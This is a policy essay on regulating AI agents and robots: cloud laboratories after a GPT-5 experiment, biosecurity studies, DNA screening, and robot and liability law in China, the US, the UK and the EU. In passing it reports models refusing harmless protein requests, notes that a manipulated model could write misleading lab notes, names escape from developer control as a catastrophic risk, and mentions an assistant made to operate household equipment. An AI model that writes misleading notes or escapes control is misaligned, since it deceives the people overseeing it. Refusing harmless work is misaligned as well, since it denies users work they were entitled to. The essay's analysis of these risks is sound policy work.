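| Checking that the equipment could run each design | A validation program |
| Writing the robots' protocols | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing, loading and unloading chemicals and plates | Mostly Ginkgo staff |
| Filling, moving and measuring the plates | Robots and instruments |
| Testing the best mixtures in larger tubes | People, by hand |

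The 40% figure comes from the tubes that people filled by hand, where mixtures generally yield more protein than in the robots' small wells. Before the fourth round, people also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper that described the record to beat. Results then improved sharply, but the experiment can't separate GPT-5's contribution from the effects of the other changes. However, before it had the paper, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that the paper reported as important.

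The laboratory let GPT-5 choose only from a list of chemicals, in permitted volumes and on a fixed plate layout, and didn't let it write instructions for the robots. The validation program rejected designs that the equipment couldn't run. Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates that the robots ran in the six main rounds. One overfilled its wells. For the other, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so each well contained little except two sugars and made no protein.

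The second plate passed validation because the robots could run it, even though the experiment was pointless. A check like this would also pass a dangerous experiment that the robots could run. The list of permitted chemicals was probably the better safeguard in this project, because a model that can choose only ordinary laboratory ingredients has few ways to do harm, whatever its goal.

*The Risks and Rewards of Embodying Artificial Intelligence with Cloud‐Based Laboratories*, a 2025 journal article, describes AI as becoming "embodied" in such laboratories. That word would fit a model that controls the instruments directly. GPT-5 was more like a customer filling in an order form, because Ginkgo's software controlled the robots and could reject a design.

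### What agents can do, and what novices couldn't

Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write the robots' protocols, so the project doesn't show whether the model could have written them. Other tests suggest agents can do this kind of work. In *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tests that includes writing code for liquid-handling robots, every agent outperformed the median expert.

RAND has tested whether AI agents can turn a design on a screen into physical DNA. Brady and colleagues gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a simulated benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), which summarises the study, older models consistently made a mistake that would have ruined the result, while the three newest met every criterion. All three now have more capable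 successors. The researchers also had real DNA made from one agent's design for a harmless fluorescent protein, and bacteria carrying that DNA glowed green.

Four of the eight models refused every request that involved a virus, and two refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. Brady and colleagues made no serious attempt to bypass these refusals, so they warn against relying on them.

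A second RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), looked at an earlier stage of the work, testing seven models on specialised programs that predict how proteins behave or design new ones. Many models scored around 80% when asked which program suited a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Agents could operate the two programs chosen for practical tests, but most did so inconsistently. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert user might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer, often refused the riskier tasks.

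While these studies tested AI agents at computers, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

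| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI also got further through most procedures. A later pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

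The study also measured participants' manual skill. A participant could get an explanation of a procedure from a model, but still had to handle the pipette, keep the cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing how an experienced person does the procedure. A cloud laboratory's robots would do much of that manual work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not apply when models have tools that automate laboratory work.

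Robots wouldn't have solved all the participants' problems, however. Models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and a robot would have used those too. Brockmann and colleagues add that cloud laboratories can't perform every technique, and that customers still need laboratory experience to plan an experiment and anticipate where it will fail. A more direct test would give novices an agent and a cloud laboratory account, use harmless materials, and include a comparison group with the account but no agent.

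### The rules on DNA orders

A dangerous biological experiment needs biological material, and many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Until recently, American policy left these checks to the companies. On November 5, 2026, the US government published a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report relaying coverage in the journal *Science*, says these suppliers must verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from about October 2027.

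Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress. But Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that a buyer could still divide an order among several suppliers, and that the policy doesn't cover researchers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new synthesis machines, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that Congress would have to extend the system to everyone else.

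Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reports that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening measures. Hopkins expects foreign suppliers to adopt American rules if they want to sell to American customers. That could happen faster than an international agreement, but suppliers with no American business would not have that reason to comply. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) argues that uneven rules and resources reinforce each other over time, and that screening works best as one of several imperfect safeguards.

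If a federally funded customer has DNA delivered to a cloud laboratory, these rules require an approved supplier to screen it. The requirements that 王 describes don't cover the experiments the laboratory then performs.

### Export controls and laboratory law

Export controls may also apply, because the customer and the laboratory may be in different countries. Governments wrote these controls mainly for shipments of physical goods. Brockmann and colleagues examine what the controls mean for a cloud laboratory under EU law and the guidelines of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

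| What crosses the border | Do export controls apply? |
|---|---|
| Samples or finished products | Yes, if they are on a control list, or if the exporter knows they may be meant for a weapons programme |
| Experimental designs and data | Sometimes, but basic scientific research is exempt |
| Use of the laboratory's software through a browser | Only for controlled software, and countries disagree about whether remote access is an export |
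| The automated experiment, as a service | Unclear, because it doesn't readily fit the definition of technical assistance |

Export controls are strongest for parcels and weakest for the laboratory service itself, and they don't apply when the customer and the laboratory are in the same country. Prosecutors would have good records, since an automated laboratory logs every action. But many countries require proof that the exporter intended to break the rules, and a company whose robots only ran a customer's code could plausibly deny intent.

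A commercial cloud laboratory in the EU would usually have to use robots that comply with machinery law. The Machinery Regulation excludes temporary research machines, but the European Commission's guide to the older directive, which has the same exclusion, limits it to equipment for particular research projects. The exclusion doesn't cover machines that a laboratory installs permanently for general use. Machinery law is meant to prevent a robot arm from crushing the technician who loads the plates, but it doesn't address who sent the experiment or what the liquid in the plates could do.

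The AI Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 doesn't qualify, because people also use it for tasks such as writing essays and preparing tax returns, but an agent built only to design experiments might.

Cloud laboratories have duties when they handle material known to be dangerous. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it can hold certain pathogens and toxins, and EU law requires a risk assessment before work with genetically modified microorganisms. These duties apply whether a professor or an AI agent gives the instructions. But they cover only certain materials, and neither they nor the DNA and export rules give cloud laboratories a general duty to check who their customers are or what a series of experiments is for.

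### Why a series can be dangerous when its steps aren't

Screening works best when a single order contains something recognisably dangerous, which a laboratory protocol may not. Gault points out in a short hackathon report that a protocol can look fine at every step and still need review as a whole, because its purpose, the origin of its materials and the destination of its products also matter. The reasoning is sound, but the report presents a prototype with eight example protocols and doesn't establish how well such a review would work.

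The Ginkgo project illustrates the problem, although its chemistry was harmless. Each plate held slightly different mixtures of salts, sugars and cell extract. Someone who saw only one plate would have had trouble telling whether GPT-5 was trying to lower the cost, raise the yield or find out which ingredients ruin the reaction. The aim becomes clear only over several rounds, as the mixtures change in a consistent direction. If a customer used a different laboratory for each round, no laboratory would have enough information to work out the aim.

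Checking each order more closely doesn't solve this, partly because harmful orders are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one order in 100,000 is harmful, and that a check catches 90% of harmful orders but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For every 100,000 orders, staff would investigate about 1,000 false alarms, and the check would still miss one harmful order in ten. After a few hundred false alarms, staff would probably become less careful.

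Reviewing a whole project takes less effort than reviewing each experiment. Spending one minute on each of Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures would take 600 hours, but a person could review the aims and results of six rounds in a day or two. GPT-5 also wrote laboratory notes explaining its choices. These would help the reviewer but wouldn't be completely reliable, because a model that someone had manipulated, or that had a harmful aim of its own, could write misleading notes.

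The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* calls for DNA screening that considers function and context and can detect a design split into pieces. It also calls for objective standards for checking customers, which now depends partly on personal judgement. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* adds a requirement to keep records, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. Shared records could also reveal a project divided among several laboratories, but companies would resist sharing them because the designs of unreleased drugs are among their most valuable secrets.

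### The laboratory, the model or the robot

The robot is the worst of the three places to apply a rule against misuse. A pipetting robot makes the same movements whether the liquid is a vaccine ingredient or a poison, and its maker has no contact with the customers who send experiments to the lab years later.

A rule for models would reach further, and the RAND studies show that leading models refuse many risky requests. But the refusals also block harmless work, and a determined user can switch to a model that refuses less. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filters on biological AI tools are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new design will do. They would rather check the users, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. A cloud laboratory that screens designs faces the same uncertainty, so it has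 a reason to check its customers as well.

The main rule is best applied to the laboratory, because it can ask customers who they are and what they want, restrict which chemicals they can choose, compare successive rounds of experiments and stop the machines. Such an access rule would be a small burden while there are only a few commercial laboratories, most of which already talk to each customer at length. The burden would be greater for start-ups, which according to Brockmann and colleagues often have few staff for legal compliance. If Congress passes the cloud-laboratory bill, the National Science Foundation could make customer checks a condition of joining the network.

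A rule that covered only automated laboratories would miss contract research companies, which also run experiments for outside customers but use technicians instead of robots. According to the Effective Altruism Forum article, these companies are the greater worry for much of the most sensitive work. The duty should therefore apply to any business that runs biological experiments to order, whether robots or people carry them out.

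Even that rule wouldn't cover people with their own equipment. The article mentions liquid-handling robots that cost about $16,000, run on free software and can be programmed with an agent's help. Their owners don't need a cloud laboratory's approval, so preventing misuse would depend more on screening by DNA suppliers and safeguards in the models.

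## How China, the United States and the United Kingdom draw the line

Lawmakers can base a rule on a machine's body, on what an AI model can do, or on what a business does. For example, a duty on every business that runs biological experiments to order would apply whether or not the business uses robots. China, the United States and the United Kingdom mix these approaches, so the same product can fall under several kinds of rule.

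### China's nine planned standards for humanoids

On December 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for nine mandatory national standards that would apply to robots because they are humanoid. One would cover ethics. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the other eight would cover electrical and mechanical hazards, charging equipment, electromagnetic interference, encryption, protection of sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the complete robot. Companies in China may not make, import or sell products that fail mandatory standards.

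The ethics standard is at an earlier stage than some press reports suggest. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) calls it "draft rules", and Modern Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) calls it a published draft standard. But 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry is seeking comments on 制修订计划项目, which are projects in its plan for writing and revising standards. 李 (2026), in *人形机器人需要全生命周期的严规管控*, an editorial for the business news outlet Yicai, uses the same term. So the ministry is asking whether to write these standards and what they should cover, and the provisions in the news are an outline.

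The comment period runs from December 3 to 9, and a full draft would need its own consultation. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news summary, reports an 18-month development cycle for each standard. If that is right, none will be ready before about June 2028, close to when ISO expects to finish its standard for balancing robots.

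The ministry is acting now because humanoids are moving into home care, elderly care and childcare without binding ethical rules. According to an official cited by Modern Robotics, China built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and is expected to build more than 100,000 over the full year. Three large makers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what is technically possible, but they have an interest in requirements that their own robots already meet. The nine standards are part of a larger programme that aims for at least 100 by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

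### Which ethics provisions need a body

China already regulates companion chatbots. Five government bodies, including the ministry behind the humanoid plan, issued interim measures on April 10, 2026. The measures took effect on July 15, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described an earlier draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance beyond controlling online content.

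Whether the companion rules apply to a system depends on how it is used. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer-service bots, work assistants and educational services are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The same model could therefore come under the rules as a virtual friend but not as a homework helper.

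The table compares the planned ethics provisions for humanoids with the companion rules, whose full text comes from *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

| Planned provision for humanoids | Equally useful for a chatbot? | Closest companion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reminding people that it is a robot | Yes | Tell users that they are dealing with AI |
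| Limit excessive emotional companionship and don't encourage dependence | Yes | Don't encourage emotional dependence or addiction |
| Provide a one-click switch for the emotional mode | Yes | Provide an easy exit, which stops the whole service |
| Get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact | No | None |
| Get informed consent for data and encrypt biometric data | Yes | Encrypt or otherwise protect conversations, and get consent before training on sensitive ones |
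| Protect privacy automatically in private settings | Partly, if it can use a camera or microphone | None specific to places |
| Delete stored data within a time limit | Yes | Let users delete their conversations |
| Destroy the data on a scrapped robot | Only for the device that stores it | None |
| Give each robot a unique identifier that nobody can alter | Not in this form, because software is easy to copy | Register the algorithm with the authorities |

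Modern Robotics also relays a report that makers shouldn't put basic safety and care functions behind a paywall. It would make sense to apply this to chatbots too, so that a companion app, for example, wouldn't charge for its response to a suicidal user.

The provisions on emotions and disclosure mostly repeat duties that companion services already have. Some of those duties go further than the published outline. Providers can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user's life appears to be in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

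A companion humanoid would probably have to follow both sets of rules, because the companion rules cover interaction through text, images, audio, video and similar forms, and make no exception for machines with bodies. A talking toy bear that runs on the same model would come under the companion rules alone, because it isn't humanoid. A humanoid that stacks shelves might need an off switch for an emotional mode even if it has no such mode, unless the final standard exempts it.

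段, 王 and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that a body doesn't necessarily make an AI companion more emotionally powerful. They reason that a companion made only of text or voice leaves more to the imagination, while most robots still look and move unlike people. In their view, a body adds the risk of collisions and of recording people in private places. They offer legal reasoning rather than experimental evidence, and they expect risks to rise as robots become more lifelike. But their argument suggests that mechanical safety is a stronger reason for a humanoid standard than emotional attachment.

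One practical argument for the overlap is that the companion rules bind the company that provides the service, while a product standard would bind the robot's maker, which may have bought its model from someone else. An inspector can also check an off switch before a robot leaves the factory. The consequences differ too, because fines under the companion rules stop at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but a company can't legally sell a robot that fails a mandatory standard.

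Other Chinese rules draw wider boundaries. On November 30, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research and development on all intelligent robots, humanoid or not. 温 (2026) reports in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* that developers shouldn't optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment, and should add special human supervision for robots that keep learning. China's 2026 measures on AI ethics review depend more on a system's effects. 段 and colleagues explain that the measures require a second review by experts for some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's health or safety is at risk, which could cover an industrial robot or a program with no body.

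### One robot and several American agencies

American federal law has no general category for robots. Which agency is responsible for a product depends mainly on the purpose a company markets it for and where people use it.

| Agency | What it covers | How it controls safety |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Motor vehicles and their equipment | Makers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can order recalls |
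| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Products with a medical purpose, including some software | Many devices need its clearance or approval before sale |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Most household goods | Mandatory standards for some products, and recalls |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Workplaces | Employers must protect workers and report serious injuries |

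The same humanoid robot could fall under three of these systems, depending on its use. OSHA's rules would apply if it stacked shelves in a warehouse, and the CPSC's if a family bought it to fold laundry. If its maker sold it for lifting hospital patients, the FDA would probably regulate it as a medical device. NHTSA would have no role unless the robot were part of a vehicle.

The FDA's approach depends least on a physical body, because a program that looks for tumours in scans can be a medical device even if it runs on an ordinary computer. For software that changes after sale, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) recommends the same method for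 home robots. For a robot that gets frequent updates, such a plan would work better than a single test before sale.

Home robots have no such system. Ingold found in March 2026 that the CPSC hadn't finalised any mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI, although the agency acknowledges that products that learn after purchase can develop hazards that earlier tests missed. It is also unclear which agency should collect reports of accidents and near misses involving home robots.

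A body can draw attention away from a product's other risks. Steinberg (2025), in *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach*, points out that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) checks toys for physical hazards such as sharp edges but has no framework for psychological harm from an AI toy. The Federal Trade Commission can punish unfair or deceptive business practices. It also enforces a children's privacy law that limits what data a toy can collect, but not what the toy tells a child. State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 243, for example, requires companion-chatbot operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Just Security, a law and policy journal, considers the state laws fragmented and argues for treating emotional dependence as a risk for all ages, ideally through federal law.

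Ingold would replace the patchwork of rules with four risk tiers for embodied AI. Smart speakers and fixed cameras would be low risk, vacuum cleaners and delivery robots moderate risk, and home robots with arms high risk. Humanoids in care settings would be in the highest tier. The tiers account for both physical ability and use, which makes them more precise than a single rule for robots. But the lowest tier underestimates the risk from connected assistants, because a smart speaker can have physical effects if it controls other equipment. Nassi and colleagues made an assistant open the windows and switch on the boiler in a flat.

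The US House passed a driverless car bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but the Senate never did. Under existing law, a maker can get an exemption from federal vehicle standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, which cars without steering wheels or pedals may need. In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved a new SELF DRIVE Act that would raise the limit to 90,000 and require makers to document why their driving systems are safe.

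For humanoids, legislators have paid more attention to national security. Members of both parties introduced the American Security Robotics Act in March 2026 to stop federal agencies from buying ground robots, including humanoids, from Chinese makers. The rule would depend on where a robot came from, although a Chinese robot and an American one with the same motors and software would be equally dangerous to a person they fell on. Ingold considers broader federal rules for robots politically unlikely in the near term.

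### State and federal rules based on capability

Some US states have started by regulating the developers of large AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

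Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. None of these requires a robot body, so the law could apply to an attack on a waterworks that robot standards would not cover.

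It would also miss many ordinary robot accidents. The computing threshold is only a rough measure of capability, and a small model can control a strong arm. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. The language model inside OpenVLA, the robot-control model described earlier, has about 7 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on about 2 trillion tokens:

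6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

Even with the later training on robot movements, the total is around 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold. A company that trained only such a model would have no duties under SB 53, even if the model controlled a heavy robot arm. Lowering the threshold a thousandfold would cover the robot model, but also many text models that pose little danger.

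The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a much stricter rule based on capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it hasn't become law. According to the magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason objects that the list of traits would cover existing systems.

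The objection applies to any ban that depends on early signs of a capability. A broad list of signs can catch useful products, while a narrow one may let developers pass the danger point before the ban applies. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Neither version would limit how hard a humanoid robot may press on someone's chest. The danger the bill addresses also doesn't depend on the AI having a body, since a superintelligent system could use other people's equipment.

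State laws may also face federal opposition. Ingold notes that President Trump's Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, although the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on them. If the task force succeeded against laws like SB 53, federal agencies could still recall a dangerous car, but developers would be freed from some of the few American legal duties that depend on what their models can do.

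### Britain's answer for driverless cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to a physical product, the self-driving vehicle, on roads in Great Britain. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. To meet the Act's test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, without a person monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The safety principles behind this test must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

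The Act then assigns responsibility as follows:

1. A company applies to become the vehicle's authorised self-driving entity. It can be the carmaker or the software developer, but it must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job.
2. The government authorises the vehicle, and this company becomes responsible for making sure that it continues to meet the self-driving test, including after software updates.
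3. If the car needs someone on board who can take over, that person is the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge generally can't face prosecution for the way it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
4. If the car asks the person to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period.
5. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the duty to oversee the trip and deal with problems.

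The government can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information about safety can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. In the United States, Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of a required report. A British company that did the same could be prosecuted under these provisions.

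Under this system, the authorities know before any accident which company must answer for a self-driving car, even if its sensors, model and brakes come from three different companies. Governments could use the same method for humanoids, but the safety test would be harder to copy because housework has no equivalent of traffic law.

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 covers a much wider range of machines but sets far fewer rules for them. It gives ministers power to write safety requirements but sets none for AI itself. It defines a product as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". Ministers can regulate software as part of such an item, but a program sold alone isn't a product under the Act. They could therefore set requirements for the AI in a warehouse robot but couldn't use this power for an AI purchasing agent on a laptop.

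Cloud software is harder to classify because a planner on a distant server can control a robot's route, as a component would, without being inside the machine. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat AI supplied remotely the same as AI inside a product, and British ministers will need to address the same question if they write rules for robots. The Act also lets ministers accept compliance with EU product requirements in place of British ones, so Britain could follow the EU's machinery rules without a separate robot law. Medical devices and aircraft are outside the Act and have their own regulators.

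A developer comes under the British vehicle Act by taking responsibility for a car, and the British product Act is useful only after someone puts the software into a physical item. Neither Act imposes duties on developers just because their models are powerful.

### Where robot-specific rules add something

Rules for robots are most useful where an inspector needs to examine the machine or the way a person takes control of it. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check a humanoid's charger, and China's companion rules don't address a robot's grip, but the planned Chinese standards on electrical and mechanical safety could cover both. A standard on data recording could also help investigators find out whether the model, the motors or a person caused an accident. The British vehicle Act requires a responsible company and sets rules for handing control back to a person, neither of which general software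 law would do.

MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University as saying, "Any risk in the digital domain will be amplified in the physical domain". That is a good reason for extra tests on a car whose software someone could take over. It applies less well to emotional dependence, which a chatbot can encourage without a body. MLex also reports growing support for continuous monitoring after deployment, which would help with software updates whether they changed a robot's movements or an agent's purchases.

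A category based on human shape might also leave out a four-legged robot that could fall on someone just as hard. China could instead base its mechanical standard on whether a robot needs active control to balance, as ISO's draft does. It could keep human appearance as the test for provisions that depend on it, such as rules to prevent people from mistaking a lifelike robot for a person.

Robot rules do little about harm that AI causes through somebody else's equipment. None of the nine Chinese subjects would cover an agent that operates a pump, hires a courier or sends an experiment to a laboratory. IAPP notes that China's earlier AI regulations gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents, and its 2026 rules have begun to address them separately. In the United States and Britain, these cases fall mainly under cybersecurity, criminal and workplace law, and under rules for the businesses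 that do the physical work.

The clearest duplication is in China's provisions on AI disclosure, emotional dependence and personal data. The ministry can still avoid much of it, because it hasn't published a final text. The humanoid standard could refer to the companion rules for those duties and add only the ones that a physical robot requires, such as confirmation before intimate contact, protection in private rooms and destruction of the data on scrapped robots.

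## Which rules apply and who pays: four cases compared

Safety rules are meant to prevent injuries, and compensation law determines who pays when injuries still happen. A legal system can distinguish machines from software in its safety rules but not in its compensation law, or the reverse. Four invented cases show where the distinction still matters. In each, someone burns a forearm, misses six weeks of work and loses €20,000 in pay and medical costs.

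- **Humanoid:** A humanoid robot in a warehouse loses its grip and drops a crate of drain cleaner on a worker. The bottles burst.
- **Boiler:** A home assistant sets a gas boiler much too high, and a guest turns on the hot tap.
- **Courier:** A shop's AI agent buys an industrial cleaner and hires a courier through a website to deliver it. The seller's listing had a hazard warning, but the agent doesn't pass it on. The unlabelled bottle leaks on the receptionist who signs for it.
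- **Laboratory:** A company's AI agent orders a descaling solution from a cloud laboratory and asks for 50% acid instead of 5%. A technician at the company expects a mild liquid and spills it.

### Compensation in the European Union

The main compensation law for faulty products is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from December 9. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

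An AI assistant launched in 2025 could still come under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. An update, or learning after sale, can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product in a way the maker didn't foresee in its first risk assessment and changes or increases the danger.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or a remote server, and whether or not the user pays for it. Open-source software developed outside any business is exempt. The starting point for compensation is therefore the same for the humanoid and the three AI systems without bodies.

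Information alone is still not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An assistant that turns up a boiler does more than inform, because running the software causes the effect. A chatbot that tells the householder to turn up the boiler is harder to classify.

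A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, how other connected products may affect it, and whether it can learn after sale. A company that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour hurts someone. A warning in the manual alone doesn't make a dangerous product safe.

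A mistake by an AI system isn't automatically a defect. People know what to expect from a boiler, but it is much less clear how reliably an AI agent should notice that a bottle contains something corrosive.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that people can understand.
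2. The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that sort typically do.
4. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI system to qualify for this help.

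The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Once a claimant has proved one unit defective, a court can also treat other units in the same production series as defective. That could especially help claimants in software cases, because copies of a program share the same faults.

Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover money lost without any of these. If the laboratory order had wasted €20,000 of chemicals without burning anyone, the company would have no claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for businesses that sell an AI agent under their own brand, which are liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. It reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent.

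A company can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove that defence. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market.

Each country must put these rules into its own law by December 9, 2026, and several will probably be late. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps and AI systems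 from December 9. A directive doesn't bind private companies until national law contains it, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline might have to rely on the old rules or sue the government over the delay.

### The law that the Commission withdrew

The Product Liability Directive covers makers, importers and some sellers, but not a business that uses a product carelessly. To claim compensation from the shop that sent its AI agent on an errand, the receptionist would have to rely on national law, which generally requires proof of fault.

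The proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have made that claim easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have presumed a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it, and ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on liability for all software, partly because an AI-only law would have needed another boundary, between AI and other software. The Parliament's internal-market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued the directive would have led to fragmented national rules.

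The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official on October 6 that year. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission said that no agreement was in sight and that it would consider a revised proposal or another approach.

The argument returned a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, pointed out that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Virkkunen had also said repeatedly that the Act was enough to deal with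 autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

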